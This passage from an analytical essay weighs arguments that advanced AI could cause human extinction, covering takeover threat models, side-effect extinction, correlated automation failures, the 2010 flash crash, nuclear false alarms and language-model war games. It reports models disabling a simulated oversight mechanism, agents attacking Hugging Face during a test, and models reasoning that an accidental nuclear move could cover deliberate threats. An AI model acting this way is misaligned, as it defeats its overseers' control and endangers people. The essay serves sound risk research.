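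The available evidence supports Hinton's distinction, at least for small harms. In laboratory tests, some models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Models this capable could almost certainly have explained, if asked, why they should not lie to their overseers or break into another company's servers. A good answer in a chat is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well, though it does count against the kind of failure in which a system causes a disaster by taking an instruction too literally.

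This does not refute Thorstad, whose main point is about degree. Someone who cheats in an exam ignores a moral rule they understand, but very few cheats would kill for a better grade. None of these incidents shows how much harm a model would accept for the sake of its task, and in the laboratory cases the phrase "at all costs" was practically an instruction to ignore other considerations.

MIRI also argues that small tests cannot settle the question of degree. You cannot learn whether somebody would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. A system that cannot take over has every reason to behave well, whatever its goals. This is a fair warning against reading too much into good behaviour, but it also makes MIRI's view hard to test, because MIRI treats bad behaviour in experiments as an early sign of danger and gives good behaviour almost no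 weight.

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* relies instead on the work that future systems will do. Hard, original science would take an AI system the equivalent of years of human labour and give it many chances to do something irreversible. The report argues that we should expect misaligned goal-directed behaviour, even if today's models don't show it, because of the abilities this work requires and the imprecision of training by behaviour. That is a reason to doubt that today's examples set the upper limit, but it doesn't show how far the goals would be from what people want, which is what Thorstad asked.

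### One capable agent or many

Thorstad's catastrophic claim is about "a wide range of intelligent agents", whereas Carlsmith's premise requires only that some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways. Very few people have ever tried to conquer a continent, but those few killed millions. Even if most AI agents were restrained, the exceptions might be enough to end humanity.

If developers built 100 different powerful agents, each with an independent 1% chance of being willing to disempower humanity, the chance that at least one was willing would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a few companies build the leading models, often with similar methods, and run each model in a very large number of copies. If there were only one model, the chance would be 1%, but if that model were willing, every copy would be willing at once.

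An AI willing to end humanity might still fail, because a lone agent would have to overcome people and every other AI system they could use against it. MIRI thinks that one superintelligence could do this. It asks readers to picture, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, doing about two centuries of thinking each week. It concedes that waiting for experiments would slow them down. If this picture is roughly right, a single agent is enough. But if the most advanced system is only slightly ahead of the others, it would need allies, so it would matter again how common dangerous goals are.

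So the argument can do without Thorstad's "wide range", but it then loses the appeal of instrumental convergence, which seemed to predict what an agent would do without any knowledge of its goals. Someone who claims only that one agent in a hundred will be dangerous has to justify that figure, and only evidence about how training shapes goals could do that.

### Whether an AI has to want anything

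Some critics reject the argument because they think a computer program cannot want anything. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), recalls that this was once his main objection. In a January 2025 conversation with Yudkowsky, which was recorded but never published, he argued that an AI system would have to be capable of wanting things before it could want to kill everyone. He now counts this among the objections that people think of when they first consider the subject and that have well-known answers.

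Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, sets out the position that Gowers has reached. Write W for AI systems having wants at all, K for their wanting everyone dead, and A for their having the means to bring that about. Then

P(doom) = P(A | K, W) × P(K | W) × P(W).

Gowers puts P(W) at "basically 100%", citing the Hugging Face incident as evidence. He says a system wants something if it shows "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims" it has as a result of training, whether or not it feels an urge. This definition is close to the behavioural definition of a goal given earlier. A chess program satisfies it, so a high P(W) is easy to accept, and most of the disagreement is then about P(K | W). A system can want a high test score in this sense without wanting anything that conflicts with human survival.

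In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow thinks that even this way of speaking is misleading. Computers follow simple instructions, which can produce very complex behaviour. A mathematical result called Rice's theorem implies that no general method can determine from a program's code what its output will be like. Fortnow warns against treating our failure to understand a program as a sign that it has desires. He argues that goal-oriented behaviour comes from the system's training and is not evidence of independent agency. He worries more about people who misuse AI or trust it when they shouldn't.

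Several readers asked Fortnow whether human brains do anything fundamentally different, and one suggested that following instructions at a low level could amount to agency at a higher one. The argument for catastrophe does not depend on the answer. If a program finds a new route whenever an operator blocks the old one, the operator has the same problem whether the program has desires or only executes instructions. Gowers and MIRI would both accept Fortnow's point that the behaviour comes from training.

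MIRI uses the chess program Stockfish to show what it means by goal-oriented behaviour. Stockfish plays to win whatever its opponent does, and if the opponent spoils its plan, it immediately makes another. MIRI thinks that success at long and difficult tasks in the real world requires the same combination of a fixed aim and flexible means. One objection, raised in the discussion under *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that a program trained to win at chess does not try to win at anything else, and that developers train every AI system in an environment much simpler than the world. One participant defended MIRI, saying that the comparison is about persistence. MIRI does not expect Stockfish to take over the world, but it does expect a general system to pursue its aims there as relentlessly as Stockfish does on the board. The objection still has some force, because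 Stockfish shows persistence only within chess.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that people who speculate about superintelligence need to draw on what biologists and psychologists know about what it means for a system to have goals or interests. Without that knowledge, they risk projecting the outlook of evolved creatures onto machines. Bostrom gives a similar warning, and for that reason he dislikes Omohundro's word "drive". He notes that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to file them. He likewise treats an AI system's survival as a means to its goals, so his argument does not depend on any instinct.

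Boudry's worry is more convincing when applied to consistency. An animal that is hungry in the morning will look for food by one means or another until it has eaten. Bostrom and MIRI assume that an advanced AI would similarly hold on to its goal through changing circumstances and over long periods. A language model may work toward one outcome in one conversation and a different one in the next. Researchers have begun to measure how consistent such models' errors are.

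## Extinction as a side effect

If an AI system did keep one goal for years, it could cause human extinction without aiming to kill anyone. MIRI compares people in this position to crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders destroy without bearing it any ill will. Either a single powerful AI system or an economy of people and machines that nobody directs might cause extinction as a side effect.

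### From expansion to an uninhabitable Earth

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the best-known example, Bostrom's superintelligence that has to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people as a step in its plan, to stop them from switching it off, or it might turn their bodies into paperclips. MIRI also describes a system that kills people even though it is too powerful to regard them as a threat.

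That system seeks more energy and materials because they would help with almost any goal. It builds machines that mine, generate power and make more machines, so its industry grows exponentially. Waste heat and pollution grow with it, and MIRI thinks they could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

A rough calculation shows how fast industry would have to grow to overheat Earth in "a few months". People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, while Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from sunlight, or 120,000 trillion watts. Industry would reach that level in fewer than 13 doublings from today's size. If its power came from fusion or from collectors in space, Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so Earth's temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19, or nearly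 50°C. This would take about six months if industry doubled every two weeks, but about three centuries if it grew 3% a year. The danger therefore depends heavily on how fast machines can copy themselves, which nobody knows.

Soares describes two other routes in *But why would the AI kill us?* An AI could burn living things as fuel. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day. An AI could also surround the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would leave Earth to freeze. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the post that climate damage from rapid industrial growth is more important and more plausible than the sphere. The climate damage would also come much sooner, because overheating a planet takes far less construction than enclosing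 a star.

### What it would cost to spare people

A common reply is that space is large and Earth is small, so a superintelligence could easily leave us alone. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, d, and Earth blocks a disc with its own radius, R. The share of the Sun's output that Earth intercepts is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI system that collected all the rest could leave us our daylight and hardly notice the loss.

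Yudkowsky answers that an AI would still need a reason to spare Earth, even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. The same share of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and billionaires do not give $77 to everyone who would like it. Soares makes a similar point about the biosphere. An indifferent system could both mine asteroids and strip Earth, so all that would matter is whether Earth holds more energy than it would take to collect.

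If the system places no value on people, this answer is correct. But keeping people alive would take so few resources that very little concern for them might be enough. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks the AI's main loss would be a delay to its industrial expansion, probably of less than a month. He estimates this loss at well under one billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach. Christiano's range is between a billionth and a trillionth. He argues that with so little to lose, even a tiny preference about whether humans live or die would matter more to the AI than the resources it could gain by killing them.

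Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He expects the preferences of most minds to be similarly messy, and knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI won't care about us at all.

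### Whether slight concern would be enough

Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the online companion to his and Yudkowsky's book, explains why. Suppose an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Its other preferences could also lead it to preserve humans only after editing them to suit its taste, much as a conservationist might remove parasites from nature if that were possible.

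These examples show that an AI's slight concern for humans might not lead to a good future. They are weaker evidence that humans would go extinct, because people survive in several of them, though in miserable or diminished conditions. Far more kinds of concern would keep some humans alive than would let humanity flourish. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as dying. Soares would count an AI replacing us with an optimised facsimile as killing us. Greenblatt does not count people as dead if they agree to have their minds copied into a computer and run there.

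Trade might also give an AI a reason to spare us. Christiano and Greenblatt mean payment by a third party, whereas MIRI's point that people may have nothing worth buying applies to trade between humans and the AI. An AI might keep humans alive because it expects to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which parties that cannot communicate each do what the other would want because they predict that the other will do the same. Soares accepts that an AI might store records of human brains and sell them to aliens, but adds that people who ask him why an AI would kill us are not usually thinking of that. The argument from trade is the more speculative of the two, since it requires powerful strangers who care about us and an AI that takes them into account.

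Greenblatt estimates these risks in what he calls "pretty low-effort notes". If misaligned AI systems have taken over, he thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about an 80% chance that such a motive would be enough. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After some adjustments, including one for the possibility that the AI systems care much more about people, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. Killing during the takeover itself adds about 5 percentage points, and AI systems that actively want people dead add about 4. The total is around 25%, and he expects about half of all people to die on average.

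Setting q, the chance that everyone dies if AI systems disempower humanity, at 25% gives an extinction risk of about 1.4% on Carlsmith's original figures. In comments under Soares's post, Greenblatt first put his own estimate for extinction at about one third, and later suggested only a 20% chance that more than 99% of people would die.

An AI that cared slightly about people might still fail to save them. It might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed a serious loss. Redwood Research's notes point out that it might also never get round to helping, because organisations are bad at doing easy things that are very low priorities. Christiano is more worried about conflict between AI systems, which he considers the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. A delay of a few days would barely affect AI systems as a group, but it could make one of them lose a war with its rivals.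 The estimate of a billionth assumes that the system that spares people has no competitors.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects to Greenblatt that "Humans would fight back" as the factories spread. Levin thinks explosive industrial growth is unlikely to kill people passively and incidentally, because that would require them to lose all their power almost instantly, and so expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. The objection seems right for any expansion that people can see coming. An AI that needed to defeat people first would be killing them as a means to its goal, and only later deaths among the survivors would be a side effect of the expansion.

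### An economy with nobody in charge

Even without an AI takeover, competition can also make concern for people too great a disadvantage to sustain. Critch and Tsimerman tell a story in which nobody sets out to kill humanity. It begins in 2026, with language models handling most business correspondence. Cheap humanoid robots follow in 2027, and middle-class professionals increasingly need one to keep up at work. The robots listen patiently, and many people come to think of them as friends. A growing number of places give some robots the same legal rights as humans. AI systems also advise politicians, who all but promise to follow their advice, and in some countries AI systems later win office themselves.

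In 2030, fleets of unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They quickly outperform people at almost every remaining job and become the world's main producers and consumers, as well as the majority of voters. Stock markets can then rise while people get poorer, because the growing industries are those in which robots serve other robots.

In one region after another, solar panels and other infrastructure for machines become more profitable than crops. Some places also fill with pollution that poisons people but doesn't harm machines. People protest, but they have no economic or political power. A few turn to violence, and the machines kill them "as pests". Within a few years after farming stops worldwide, most of the remaining humans starve or die of other side effects.

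The famine depends on a particular economic failure. A landowner who cares only about income will replace crops with panels when

s > py − c,

where s is the yearly profit from a hectare of panels, p is the price of food, y is the amount of food the hectare would produce, and c is the cost of farming it. Normally this corrects itself. As farmland disappears, food becomes scarce, p rises, and farming pays again. The correction fails only if hungry people have too little money to push the price up. Productive robots are therefore not enough to cause the famine, and people must also lose nearly all their income.

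*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes how wages might collapse if companies can add AI workers faster than factories and other physical capital, making labour so plentiful that it earns very little. The report cites estimates by Barnett (2025) of a 33% chance that wages fall below subsistence level within 20 years and a 67% chance within a century. But people can also live on savings, rent, pensions and state support. The report also considers economic growth of 25% a year or more. At 25%, output would be over nine times as large after ten years, and if the cost of feeding everyone stayed the same, the share of output needed for it would fall by almost 90%. Competition for land would push the cost up, but as with the superintelligence, keeping people alive could become relatively cheaper as the machines' wealth grew.

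The story works only if a great many people and institutions fail to react. In it, no large country protects its farmland or guarantees its citizens food, although governments can already do both. Even the few humans who still own robots, and are presumably rich, don't save themselves. The robots' behaviour is odder still. Critch and Tsimerman have them pledge to give their earnings to charity when they join the workforce, but never explain why so little of that money buys food for the starving. Many humans regard the robots as friends, yet almost all of the robots are indifferent to whether humans live.

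Critch and Tsimerman offer the story as one possible answer to people who ask how AI could kill everyone, so it doesn't have to be likely. They could also reply that by the time of the famine, most voters and many officials are machines. In that case the decisive failure comes years earlier, when people could still refuse robots the vote or keep ownership in human hands. People would have to give up that power while life was still getting better for many of them.

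### Gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Krueger and colleagues, is about humans gradually losing power. As Critch and Tsimerman summarise it, humanity might slowly lose control over the large systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt because mass unemployment would give voters a strong reason to demand limits on AI, and for some time they would still be able to get them.

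Losing influence also differs from dying, and it need not last. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic way to get it back. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models one way that disempowerment could threaten survival, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities. The paper classes this risk as unintentional, and because no single agent or event causes it, much of the remedy is making sure that people's needs are met.

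Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, in which one system's influence spreads almost everywhere. An *accumulative* risk comes from smaller disruptions caused by many AI systems, each damaging part of society. The damage compounds over time and weakens society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

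Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media and constant surveillance have destroyed trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments struggling at home cannot organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

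*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk together because both build up slowly without one responsible agent. But they end very differently. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, power grids and markets break down, while in Critch and Tsimerman's, the machine economy keeps working after people can no longer eat. A breakdown would cut off electricity and spare parts for the AI systems that helped cause it, so some of the harm would stop by itself, which would not happen in a thriving machine economy.

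Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected. The COVID-19 pandemic began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, because the people who depend least on those connections would lose least when they failed. Kasirzadeh is arguing about existential catastrophe, however, which doesn't require everyone to die.

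### Between accident and goal pursuit

Side-effect extinction resembles an accident in that nobody wants the deaths, but it is more like goal pursuit in how hard it is to stop. A superintelligence would work around one country's ban on taking farmland, and investors in the machine economy could do the same by building their panels elsewhere. Owners who hold back out of concern for their neighbours lose business to competitors who build anyway.

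A worldwide ban on converting farmland would probably work differently in the two cases. A superintelligence could foresee the ban and act first, perhaps by hiding its plans or turning governments against each other. In a machine economy, some owners would lobby against the ban, but others make their living from selling food, and no one would be coordinating all of them. If governments could agree on the ban and enforce it, the conversion would probably stop. The machine economy is therefore closer to an accident than the superintelligence is, although it is much harder to stop than a single laboratory failure.

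Steady expansion could cause extinction because it continues for as long as there is something left worth taking, whereas a one-off disaster leaves survivors a chance to rebuild. In a machine economy, however, owners have the least reason to buy cold, remote or barren land, where a few people might go on fishing or herding. Heat or poison in the air would reach those people too, so a machine economy is more likely to cause extinction by changing the whole planet than by buying up its farmland.

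## How an AI accident could reach global scale

Nobody works to spread an accident, whereas damage in a machine economy spreads because owners profit from it. Most accidents stay small, as when a robot injures one worker or a program deletes one company's records. To become global, an accident has to pass through three stages. Something goes wrong (the trigger), the failure causes further failures elsewhere (the spread), and the people and devices that could stop it act too late or fail.

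A little arithmetic shows why the spread matters so much. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One trigger then leads to

1 + R + R² + R³ + …

failures in total. If R is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − R), which is 2 failures when R is 0.5 and 100 when R is 0.99. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the failures can continue until nothing is left to break or somebody brings R down. Connecting systems more closely can therefore turn a nuisance into a disaster even if things go wrong no more often than before.

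*The AI Risk Spectrum* treats accidents mainly as a factor that makes other dangers, such as misuse, more likely and more severe. An accident could threaten humanity by itself only if it spread worldwide and every attempt to stop it failed.

### Perrow and the high-reliability researchers

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will produce serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, which means that each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and few chances to isolate a failed part. As a result, several minor faults can combine in a way nobody has thought of and spread before anyone understands what is happening.

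Perrow's leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which no single fault explains. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Another instrument misled them into thinking the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

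Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem. Staff in a complex system need freedom to investigate and improvise, but staff in a tightly coupled system must immediately follow a fixed procedure, and he thought no organisation could accommodate both. He also warned that safety devices add parts, which creates new ways for faults to combine.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with very few disasters. They found constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small errors in air traffic control and on US Navy aircraft carriers. The navy is strictly hierarchical, but even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing. This directly answers Perrow, because it shows an organisation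 switching between central control and improvisation as the situation requires.

Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a long run without an accident might be luck. The Berkeley work is limited because its best cases are organisations that repeat the same task thousands of times and learn from mistakes they survive. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found a series of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better. Companies that deploy AI have the added difficulty of replacing their models so often that experience with one may not apply to the next.

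### One flaw in many copies

A bank's thousand loan officers make different mistakes. If the bank replaces them with a thousand copies of one AI model, an application that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others. When several systems fail at once for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Suppose each of n copies makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

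σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If the copies' errors are independent, the variance of their average error approaches zero as the number of copies, n, grows, but if the errors have a positive correlation ρ, it never falls below ρσ², where σ² is the variance of a single copy's error. With a thousand copies and a correlation of 0.1, the average error is typically about ten times as large as it would be if the errors were independent.

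Researchers have begun to look for this effect in finance. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that when language models traded on deliberately misleading information, the market's tracking error, a measure of how far it strays from a benchmark, was five to seven times that of a baseline with only random noise. The models' failures were synchronised. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) considers millions of AI advisers that each manage an ordinary customer's savings but run on the same few models, perhaps because each customer chose the best adviser available. These advisers could all sell at once even if their customers held different investments.

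Christiano described a much larger version in *What failure looks like* (2019), where he called it a correlated automation failure. It begins in a period of strain, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail because conditions differ from those in their training. Their failures create unfamiliar conditions for other systems, which then fail too, and frightened people make further mistakes. Society already depends so heavily on automation that it cannot recover.

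Christiano's scenario is only partly an accident. Some of his systems have learned to seek influence, and they stop cooperating once they would gain more from a breakdown than from the existing order. In the discussion below the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at the same moment, which might be impossible to recover from but is very unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate. This is a good objection, but it applies only to the goal-directed part of the story, because copies with the same flaw can fail together without coordinating. Christiano said in a comment that his median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

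Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, crashing about 8.5 million of them by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. The update could crash only computers that ran both Windows and CrowdStrike's software, so fewer than 1% of Windows computers were affected.

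A security program does one job, but copies of a single AI model might approve loans, schedule hospital staff and balance a power grid, so one flaw could affect all of that work. A faulty model can also keep acting on its own when a faulty computer would simply stop. Shared failures are well documented in ordinary software and in simulated markets, but it is still conjecture that one could become too large to recover from.

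### The flash crash of 2010

Automated systems can also cause a large failure when none of them is faulty, if they react to one another faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* puts the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission investigated the crash together, and *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* presents their findings.

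A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for about nine minutes and then began selling aggressively. Their selling raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster.

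The fall then spread from futures to shares. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the futures fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which pulled share prices down by a similar amount. A minute later, the high-frequency traders were rapidly passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

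A simplified model shows how the selling program could feed on this. Let V be the trading volume in one minute and B the volume that has nothing to do with the program. The program sells 0.09V contracts in the next minute, and each of those changes hands k times. The next minute's volume is then

B + 0.09k × V.

The number 0.09k plays the same role as R did earlier. If each contract changes hands five times, volume settles at about 1.8 times B. If each changes hands twelve times, 0.09k is above 1 and volume keeps growing until something interrupts it. The program's rule assumed that heavy trading meant plenty of willing buyers. But as Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, explained in Euromoney's *Securities trading*, much of the volume that day was positions moving between fast traders, and somebody still had to be willing to hold them for more than a few seconds.

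An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers came back, prices soon recovered, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short if important news were driving the market down.

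The crash fits Perrow's theory well, because the selling program and the fast traders' computers all did roughly what their owners had designed them to do. In 2015, American prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the fall by placing large fake orders. But the safeguard supports Perrow's critics, because a simple device stopped the fall before anyone understood what was happening.

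None of this required modern AI. Automated trading was already this fast in 2010, and language models are slower than the programs high-frequency traders use. But language models could make automated traders more alike and let them act with less supervision. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes how similar training data might lead many AI traders to sell at once, but calls the resulting crash only "mechanistically plausible". The measured case was also easier to reverse than a military accident would be, because an exchange can cancel trades but a missile strike cannot be undone.

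### Accidental military escalation

At 2:25 on the morning of 3 June 1980, a display at the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's nuclear bombers, showed two missiles approaching from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what followed. Within about two minutes, bomber crews had orders to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD, the command that collected data from the warning radars and satellites, reported that no sensor had detected an attack. But false numbers kept appearing, with one display showing 2,020 land-based missiles on their way and another showing 220 that had supposedly landed. A command aircraft took off in the Pacific before the alert ended, 33 minutes after it began. Three days later, the error recurred while NORAD was trying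 to reproduce it, and the crews again started their engines.

A 47-cent computer chip triggered the alarm by inserting the digit 2 at random into messages from NORAD to other command centres. NORAD sent these messages constantly, partly to check that the lines were working, and this check gave the fault a way to spread. The alarm went no further because officers could compare the displays with data directly from sensors. The same comparison had ended an earlier alarm in November 1979, when a simulated attack got into the live warning system. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles.

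An official investigation gave some support to both theories of accidents. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the US General Accounting Office (GAO) judged that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable. But because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions", it was less hopeful about preventing alarms like the one in March 1980, when a Soviet training launch briefly appeared to be heading for the United States.

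Triggers were very common. In 1979 and 1980, officers held first-level conference calls for between 1,500 and 2,000 events a year, and fewer than 100 a year looked like a possible threat to North America. GAO lists five events between October 1979 and June 1980 that went to a second level, although *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* disputes the last of them. None reached the third level, which would have brought in the president. The arrangements for stopping a false alarm therefore worked every time, but two years is a short time to judge a system that must never fail.

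AI could make such an alarm harder to stop. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* asks readers to imagine that the officers had been looking at a sophisticated AI system's assessment. They gave too much weight even to a column of random numbers, and they would probably have given more to a well-argued report. Calling NORAD might not have helped either if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this promise offers less protection if those humans cannot check what they are told.

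#### What language models do in war games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crisis games. On each turn, both sides chose secretly from about 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only 25% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games, but did so in every game with a time limit.

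Payne also built accidents into the rules. Any nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of being one to three steps more severe than intended, and only the side that took it knew it was a mistake. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, and in two of those an accident had raised GPT-5.2's choice to the maximum.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique whose title parodies the coverage of the study, points out that these accidents could only make things worse. In the two decisive cases, the game also ended immediately, leaving no chance to explain the mistake or limit the damage. The rules also largely explain the 86% figure. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one accident in 20 such actions is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The two accidental wars therefore don't indicate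 how often real accidents would happen.

The models' private reasoning about accidents is more informative. In one passage Payne quotes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that its opponent didn't know a move had been accidental, and that this could provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats. GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now think it unpredictable, and treated this as an opportunity. In a real crisis, the safest response would usually be to tell the other side that the move was a mistake. However, these passages were selected from a very large record, and the object of the game was to win.

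Models look more restrained when they answer a single question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios and put them to eight models, varying the country and the wording and asking each version five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but threats of nuclear force made up 8% to 22%, depending on the model. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on another 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

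This instability is dangerous in an adviser, because the same request could produce a threat one day and restraint the next. But it also means that copies of a model don't all make the same mistake at once, as they would if the flaw were completely shared. Some of the flaw is shared, and it shows up in the averages across all models, where nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the country receiving the advice was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may reflect real military doctrine, and they have no human answers for comparison.

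Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide evidence about language models but very little about crises managed by people. They suspect that the models escalate because the published literature on nuclear strategy discusses threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Their first point would be reassuring if governments kept models away from decisions in a nuclear crisis, but less so if an official relied on one for a list of options.

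Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, add that a large autonomous army could attack people because of a mistaken command. As with the automated border forces described earlier, the machines would be aiming at their targets, so only the trigger and the spread would be accidental. False alarms have been documented, and some models have escalated conflicts in war games. The idea that an AI error could start a real war combines these two facts, but no such case has been documented. It is also uncertain whether such a war could kill everyone.

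### Processes that copy themselves

A war uses up weapons, whereas a self-copying process produces more of itself as it spreads. If one copy becomes two in time T, then after time t the number of copies is

N(t) = 2^(t/T).

A process that copies itself can grow from one copy to more than eight billion in only 33 doublings. Its early stages are easy to miss, and by the time it has used up 1% of a resource, it is fewer than seven doublings from using up all of it. No real process keeps doubling forever, so the danger depends on which resource it runs out of first.

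#### The Morris worm

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction, he wanted to expose weak security and meant the worm to use little computing time. Before installing itself on a computer, the worm checked for an existing copy. Morris realised that administrators could keep it out by making their machines always report a copy, so he programmed it to install itself anyway one in every seven times that a machine reported one.

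He had badly underestimated how often the worm would ask. Suppose each copy makes r attempts an hour. Once every vulnerable computer has a copy, every attempt gets a yes, and one in seven still produces a new copy. The number of copies N then grows at the rate

dN/dt = (r/7) × N,

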